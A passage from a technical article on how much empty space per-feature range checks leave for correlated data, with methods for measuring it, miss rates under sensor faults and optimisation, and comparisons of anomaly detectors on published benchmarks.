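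Low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't keep the number of records needed for the hull from growing exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found this growth in simulations with data on a curve that bends through all the available dimensions. The number stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat subspace of fixed dimension. By contrast, the volume of a thin tube around the data depends on the intrinsic dimension, however much the curve bends. Small boxes can follow such a curve with far fewer records than its hull needs.

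### Does being outside the hull matter?

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images when each pixel is a feature. The same was true of the CIFAR-10 test images in a network layer with only 64 features. A check that accepts only points inside the hull would therefore reject all of these test images.

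The images were outside the hull, but not extremely far from it. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image's distance from the hull was about a quarter of the distance between the two most distant training images. An engineer could use an image's distance from the hull as a score, but would have to choose the cutoff from other data.

Models also do fairly well outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on 109 data sets and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Random forests scored 0.88 inside the hull and 0.82 outside, support vector machines 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78. A hull check would therefore reject many cases that the model would classify correctly. Barbiero and colleagues also note that a point inside the hull can be harder to predict than one just outside if the records around it are sparse.

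False alarms matter much less when a program is searching for a good state. A monitor that rejects 86% of normal inputs is useless, but a search can ignore most normal states and still succeed if some of the remaining ones are good. This is why the hull could improve the searches by Zhu and Burer even though it would make a poor filter for images.

### Tests on known shapes

Computer graphics allows a more direct test, because we know an object's true shape and can check whether a point is inside it. Liu and colleagues tried several shapes besides the ordinary box on their flat, solid and rotating objects, with the following false-positive rates.

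| Shape | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 28.4% | 28.5% | 81.7% |
| Rotated box | 27.0% | 26.1% | 76.2% |
| Rotated ellipsoid | 28.8% | 29.1% | 74.2% |
| Hierarchy of boxes | 10.4% | 10.0% | 39.8% |
| Neural network | 3.2% | 4.2% | 10.9% |

Rotation hardly helped, because these objects are not thin and slanted like the wheel-speed data. In four dimensions, any single box or ellipsoid gave wrong acceptances most of the time, while a hierarchy of small boxes halved that rate.

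The box's false acceptances also rose with dimension when the researchers tested rays instead of points, from 43.9% to 69.3% and then 70.3%. For box-shaped regions, they rose from 11.0% to 18.9% and then 38.0%. For planes, they fell from 21.3% to 19.1% and then 3.6%, probably because a plane that hits the box usually hits the object too. Whether false acceptances rise with dimension therefore depends on what is tested against the box.

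The neural network was by far the tightest shape, but it was trained on points both inside and outside each object, and an engineer usually has no outside points. It was also about 27 times slower than a box. It almost never rejected a point inside the object, but there was no guarantee that it never would.

### Comparing the shapes

The shapes compare as follows for $d$ features and $n$ training records. The empty-space values for the first three shapes are for ten Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair.

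| Shape | Cost | Empty space left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $2d$ numbers | 99.99998% | at most $2d/(n+1)$ |
| Rotated box | $d^2+2d$ numbers | 99.75% | at most $2d/(n+1)$ if the axes are fixed in advance |
| Ellipsoid | $d(d+3)/2$ numbers | none if Gaussian; includes the hole in a ring | set by the radius if Gaussian |
| Octagon | $2d^2$ numbers | none for wheel speeds; misses dependence among three features | at most $2d^2/(n+1)$ |
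| Union of $m$ boxes | $2dm$ numbers | 73% for four wheel speeds and 60 boxes | at most $2dm/(n+1)$ if the grouping rule is fixed in advance |
| Convex hull | all $nd$ numbers and a linear program per state | dents and holes | 5% of MNIST images with 10 features, 86% with 30 |

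## How can the empty part be measured, and when is it harmless?

Every tighter shape needs more storage, needs more training records or raises more false alarms, so it helps to know how empty a particular box is before replacing it. An engineer can estimate this in three ways from the same training data, but the answers can differ widely.

### The determinant of the correlation matrix

The quickest method uses only the correlations. The engineer estimates the correlation matrix from the training data and finds its eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_1,\dots,\hat\lambda_d$. The estimated dependence factor is

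$$\exp\Bigl(\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_j \ln\hat\lambda_j\Bigr),$$

which is the square root of the determinant. For Gaussian data, multiplying it by the shape factor gives the filled fraction.

With few records this estimate is too small, as Zhao's figures showed, and a rough calculation gives the size of the error. Even if the features are independent, each of the $d(d-1)/2$ sample correlations differs from zero by chance, and its square averages about $1/n$ for $n$ records. When the correlations are small, the logarithm of the determinant is roughly minus the sum of their squares. The logarithm of the dependence factor is then about

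$$-\frac{d(d-1)}{4n}$$

when it should be zero. Keeping this error near 10% takes about $2.5d^2$ records, or 25,000 for 100 features.

To correct for sample size, the engineer can shuffle each column separately and recalculate the determinant. Shuffled features have a true dependence factor of 1, so any shortfall comes from the sample size. For roughly Gaussian data, the real records have about the same proportional shortfall, so she can divide the real estimate by the shuffled one. This fails if there are no more records than features, because both determinants are then zero. The correction also doesn't account for dependence without correlation, such as the ring of sine and cosine signals.

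### Random points in the box

The second method requires no assumption about the shape of the data. The engineer rescales every range to run from 0 to 1, draws points uniformly in the box and finds the training record nearest to each. She estimates the filled fraction as the share of points within a chosen distance of their nearest record.

The result depends heavily on that distance. For two wheel-speed sensors, the true figure is 3.3%. With enough records to cover their band of readings completely, the method gives the following estimates.

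| Distance allowed | Estimated filled fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.03 m/s | 3.6% |
| 0.3 m/s | 6.1% |
| 1.5 m/s | 17% |
| 3 m/s | 29% |

The smallest distance looks best here only because the records are so dense. With 1,000 records, it would give about 0.3%, because most of the band would lie more than 0.03 m/s from any record.

With many features, there may be no distance that works. For example, if 10,000 records have ten independent, evenly spread features, the true filled fraction is 100%, but balls of radius 0.1 around the records cover at most 0.00026% of the box. The radius would have to be at least 0.36 for the balls' combined volume to equal the box's, and a radius that large would hide a band as thin as the one for wheel speeds.

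A reasonable way to choose the distance is to hold out some real records and use the distance that accepts 99% of them. The estimate then has a known false-alarm rate but still changes with the number of records.

Random sampling is also a poor way to measure a very small fraction. Readings from the four wheel sensors fill 0.0018% of their box, so on average only one random point in 55,000 lands in the occupied region. After 10,000 points without a hit, the engineer could say with 95% confidence only that the fraction is below about 0.03%.

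She can do better by working in stages if she has a rule for the occupied region. For the wheel sensors, she first measures what share of the box has a gap of at most 15 m/s between the highest and lowest readings. She then draws points only from that region and measures what share have a gap of at most 7.5 m/s, and so on down to 0.5 m/s. Each of the six stages keeps about an eighth to a third of the previous region, a share she can measure well with a few thousand points. She multiplies the six shares to get the filled fraction.

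### Shuffling the columns

The third method measures more directly what the range check misses. The engineer fits a joint detector, which considers the features together, and sets it to accept 99% of real records held out of the fit. She then shuffles each column of the training data separately and runs the detector on the resulting rows. The range check accepts all these rows because every value comes from the training data. The share that the joint detector rejects, beyond the 1% it rejects anyway, measures how much the range check misses when features lose their dependence.

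Two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9 show how this works. The ellipse that holds 99% of the real pairs is

$$\frac{u^2}{1.9}+\frac{v^2}{0.1}\le 9.21,$$

where $u$ is the sum of the two standardised features divided by $\sqrt2$ and $v$ is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$. In the real data $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it rarely gets near the edge of the ellipse at 0.96. Shuffling removes the correlation and raises that standard deviation to 1. About 34% of shuffled pairs then have a $v$ beyond 0.96, and the narrowing of the ellipse towards its ends excludes a few more, for a total of about 35%.

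| Correlation | Share of the touching box outside the ellipse | Share of shuffled pairs outside the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 77% |

The share of shuffled rows that fall outside the ellipsoid is always lower than the empty fraction here, because shuffled Gaussian pairs seldom reach the corners of the box. With ten features and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, that share is about 98.6%.

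Shuffling a single column simulates one sensor that reports ordinary values from the wrong moment. In the ten-feature example, the ellipsoid rejects about 37% of these rows. An engineer can repeat this for each column to find out which sensors can be checked against the others and which could fail unnoticed.

The main weakness of this measurement is that its accuracy depends on the joint detector. For the ring of sine and cosine signals, a detector that models the ring's shape would reject roughly 80% of shuffled pairs. An ellipse fitted to the same data would reject only about 40%, because it accepts every point in the hole. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that the box has little empty space where it matters or that the detector misses it.

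### Rescaling a feature

Volume depends on how the engineer records each feature. The careful drivers in the first example kept their sideways acceleration below 3 m/s². Suppose they drove at 0 to 30 m/s on bends with a radius of 5 to 1,000 metres. The engineer could record each bend by its sharpness, its radius or the logarithm of its radius.

| Second feature | Filled fraction |
|---|---|
| Sharpness (one divided by the radius) | 24% |
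| Logarithm of the radius | 56% |
| Radius | 90% |

The range check accepts the same drives in all three cases. If bends are measured by radius, most of the box is wide bends, which are safe at any of these speeds, but if they are measured by sharpness, tight bends fill most of the box and wide ones take up a thin strip.

Using ranks removes this ambiguity. If the engineer replaces each value with its position in the sorted training data, divided by the number of records, every feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Taking a logarithm leaves the ranks unchanged because it preserves the order of the values. Switching from sharpness to radius reverses the order, which produces a mirror image with the same volume.

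Picking a uniform random point in the box of ranks means picking one recorded value per feature at random, as column shuffling does. The filled fraction in ranks is therefore the share of shuffled rows that land in the occupied region. For the pair with a correlation of 0.9, the ellipse fills about 65% of the box in ranks, compared with 34% of the smallest box around it in the original units.

### Copies and impossible combinations

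Using ranks doesn't solve the problem of duplicated features. If a log stores one thermometer's reading in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the filled fraction is zero. A range check would accept 10 °C together with 100 °F, but the software calculates one number from the other and will never produce that pair unless it has a bug. The second column therefore makes the box empty without adding any situation the car could meet.

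Two separate thermometers could give that same pair of readings, because either one can break. So before measuring anything, the engineer should list which features can change separately. When she shuffles, she should move features from the same source together, or shuffle the raw readings and recalculate everything derived from them. Otherwise, the joint detector will reject rows that could never occur.

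Physics also rules out much of the box, such as the 28 m/s turn on a 5-metre circle. But a range check tests reported numbers, and a stuck steering sensor or someone feeding the car false signals could report the sharpest turn while the car is on a motorway. If the car's software sets the speed from these readings, it will respond to a turn that doesn't exist.

A combination of feature values is unreachable only if neither the world nor the measuring equipment can produce it. Even then, a program that searches a simulator or a fitted model can enter the combination if the software accepts it.

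### From volume to miss rate

Let $E$ be the part of the box outside the occupied region, and let $q$ be the probability density of the states that arise in use. The *miss rate*, the probability that a state lands in the empty part and still passes the range check, is

$$P(X\in E)=\int_E q(x)\,dx.$$

The miss rate equals the empty fraction only if the states in use are spread evenly over the box, which almost never happens. For ten Gaussian features with correlations of 0.9 and a box that touches the 99% ellipsoid, the empty fraction is 99.99998%, but the miss rate depends on how the system is used.

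| States in use | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| From the same source as the training data | at most 1% |
| One feature reports ordinary but unrelated values | about 37% |
| All ten features lose their dependence | about 98.6% |
| An optimiser picks the best state in the box for a linear reward | 100% |

The first row would stay at 1% or less with a thousand features, so a nearly empty box can work for years in a system that nobody changes. The middle rows apply only while something is broken. If one sensor fails in one record out of 10,000, the failures add less than 0.004% to the overall miss rate.

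As long as no weight is zero, the optimiser in the last row goes to a corner of the box, and every corner lies outside the ellipsoid. Even if only 1% of the box were empty, the miss rate would still be 100% if the reward peaked there, and the optimiser would return to the same state every time.

Shuffled rows are a poor test for this last case. They contain each value about as often as the training data do, so rows with all ten features near their extremes almost never appear. An engineer has to run an optimiser instead, for example by searching the box for the highest reward and checking whether the joint detector accepts the result.

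### When a new combination does no harm

A state in the empty part causes harm only if the reward or model is wrong there. One case in which it stays right is when the features really act separately, so that the true reward is a sum of one function per feature:

$$r(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d).$$

If the designer has each function right over its whole range, the sum is right everywhere in the box, however empty the box is.

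For two features, this means three known rewards determine a fourth. Suppose a passenger rates taxi rides by length and cabin temperature, and so far only short rides have had cool cabins.

| | Cool cabin | Warm cabin |
|---|---|---|
| 20-minute ride | 10 | 8 |
| 40-minute ride | unseen | 3 |

If length and temperature act separately, a warm cabin lowers the score by 2 points on any ride, so the unseen ride should score 5. An engineer can test this assumption only where the data contain all four combinations of two lengths and two temperatures, by checking that the two diagonals of the resulting two-by-two table have the same sum.

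Speed and following distance fail this test. Closing the gap by 40 metres is harmless in a traffic queue but deadly at 30 m/s, so no sum of a speed term and a gap term can describe the danger.

Even when the true reward is a sum, weights fitted to dependent features can be wrong. If two features were always equal in training, the weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) fit equally well, but they give rewards of 1 and 5 when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. A designer who sets the weights from her own knowledge avoids this problem.

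Ordinary models also often predict well on unfamiliar inputs, as the modest loss of accuracy outside the convex hull showed. Those inputs came from the same collections as the training data, so the result supports the first row of the miss-rate table. We can't infer from it how accurate the models would be if a sensor broke or an optimiser chose the inputs.

### What anomaly benchmarks show

Checking how often real anomalies fall into the blind spot is one way to judge how much it matters in practice. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* separates univariate anomalies, which are visible in a single feature, from *dependency anomalies*, which are visible only in a combination of features.

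That paper, from 2023, compares 32 detectors, and several popular ones score each feature alone. HBOS, for example, draws a histogram of each feature and gives a record the score

$$s(x)=\sum_j -\ln h_j(x_j),$$

where $h_j$ is the height of the histogram at the record's value. ECOD and COPOD also treat each feature separately. All three use more information than a range check, because they notice rare values inside the range as well as values beyond it. But a record made of common values gets a low score from any of them, however strange the combination. *LLM as an Algorithmist*, in which a language model looks for the weak points of detectors, describes this in 2025 as the hard case for ECOD.

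*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 detectors that use no labels on 57 data sets and found none significantly better than all the others. HBOS, ECOD or COPOD came first or tied for first on 16 of the data sets, slightly more than three of 14 detectors would be expected to win by chance.

Later tests were less favourable. The table gives average scores, where 100 means a detector ranks every anomaly above every normal record and 50 is the score expected from guessing. KNN and LOF are joint detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours. The first column averages the published results for the 57 data sets, and the second comes from *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025).

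| Detector | Features considered | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | one at a time | 72 | 71 |
| COPOD | one at a time | 72 | 70 |
| ECOD | one at a time | 72 | 70 |
| KNN | together | 69 | 80 |
| LOF | together | 62 | 80 |

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 75 for COPOD, 74 for ECOD and 82 for LOF.

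The single-feature detectors' scores barely changed between the tests, while the joint detectors' scores rose by 11 and 18 points. The most likely reason is that Han and colleagues left anomalies in the training data. Anomalies that lie close together make one another look normal to a detector that compares neighbours. On one set of breast-cancer records, LOF scored 41 in their test and 96 in the 2026 paper, while COPOD scored above 99 in both. Engineers usually build a range check from records of normal operation, so the 2026 scores are probably the better guide.

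Scores vary widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. In the 2022 results, KNN scored 97 and ECOD 46 on recordings of vowels, while KNN scored 77 and ECOD 94 on heart-monitoring data.

Adding pairs of features to a single-feature detector doesn't reliably help. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (Islam, 2025) added a two-dimensional histogram for every pair of features to HBOS and tested the result on 17 data sets. The score rose on ten of them, including from 70 to 85 on glass measurements, and fell on six. The average fell from 78.5 to 77.9. The worst losses were on digit images, where 64 or 100 features produce thousands of pairs and many histogram cells probably held too few records.

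### Anomalies that break only the dependence

Han and colleagues also made artificial dependency anomalies. They modelled how the features of normal records depend on one another, then generated anomalies in which each feature has the same distribution as before but is independent of the others, much as column shuffling does. KNN detected these anomalies best, and LOF came second.

A simple calculation shows why single-feature scores do badly on these anomalies. Suppose ten features are exact copies of one another, and a detector adds up $-\ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one recorded. The average total is 10 for both normal and shuffled records. But a normal record is either ordinary in all ten features or extreme in all ten, so the highest totals belong to normal records. An alarm set to go off for 1% of normal records will go off for fewer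 than one shuffled record in a billion. The detector's ranking score would still be 61, because shuffled records seldom have very low totals either. A ranking score above 50 therefore doesn't guarantee that an alarm will catch these anomalies.

Joint detectors can find them. A density model in *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) scored between 76 and 99 on sixteen data sets with dependency anomalies made in the same way, although it detected anomalies far from the data more easily.

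Real benchmarks may contain few anomalies of this kind. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue that the anomalies in the 57 data sets mostly resemble random noise added to every feature. Such anomalies tend to stand out in individual features too, which would explain why single-feature detectors do fairly well on average.

Ding and colleagues' benchmark has 2,446 data sets, some with anomalies designed to break the dependence between features. One method flips a value's position in its distribution, so a value higher than 90% of the others is replaced by one higher than only 10%. The new value is within the feature's range but no longer fits the rest of the record. TabPFN-OD, which predicts each feature from the others and averages the errors, did best of the four detectors they compared in detail on these anomalies. They note that its underlying model had been trained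 on similar artificial data. On another kind of anomaly, made by increasing the spread of some features, its average rank was only 8.4. None of the 14 detectors in the benchmark scores each feature alone, so the benchmark doesn't measure how far such detectors fall behind.

*uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts each feature from the others, after compressing the data into fewer features. It divides each squared error by the error expected for similar records, so that a noisy relationship doesn't cause constant alarms. Of the 57 older data sets, it had the best average rank on those with medium or large numbers of features. On the data sets with the most features, its average score was about 2.8% higher than the best of the 26 other detectors.
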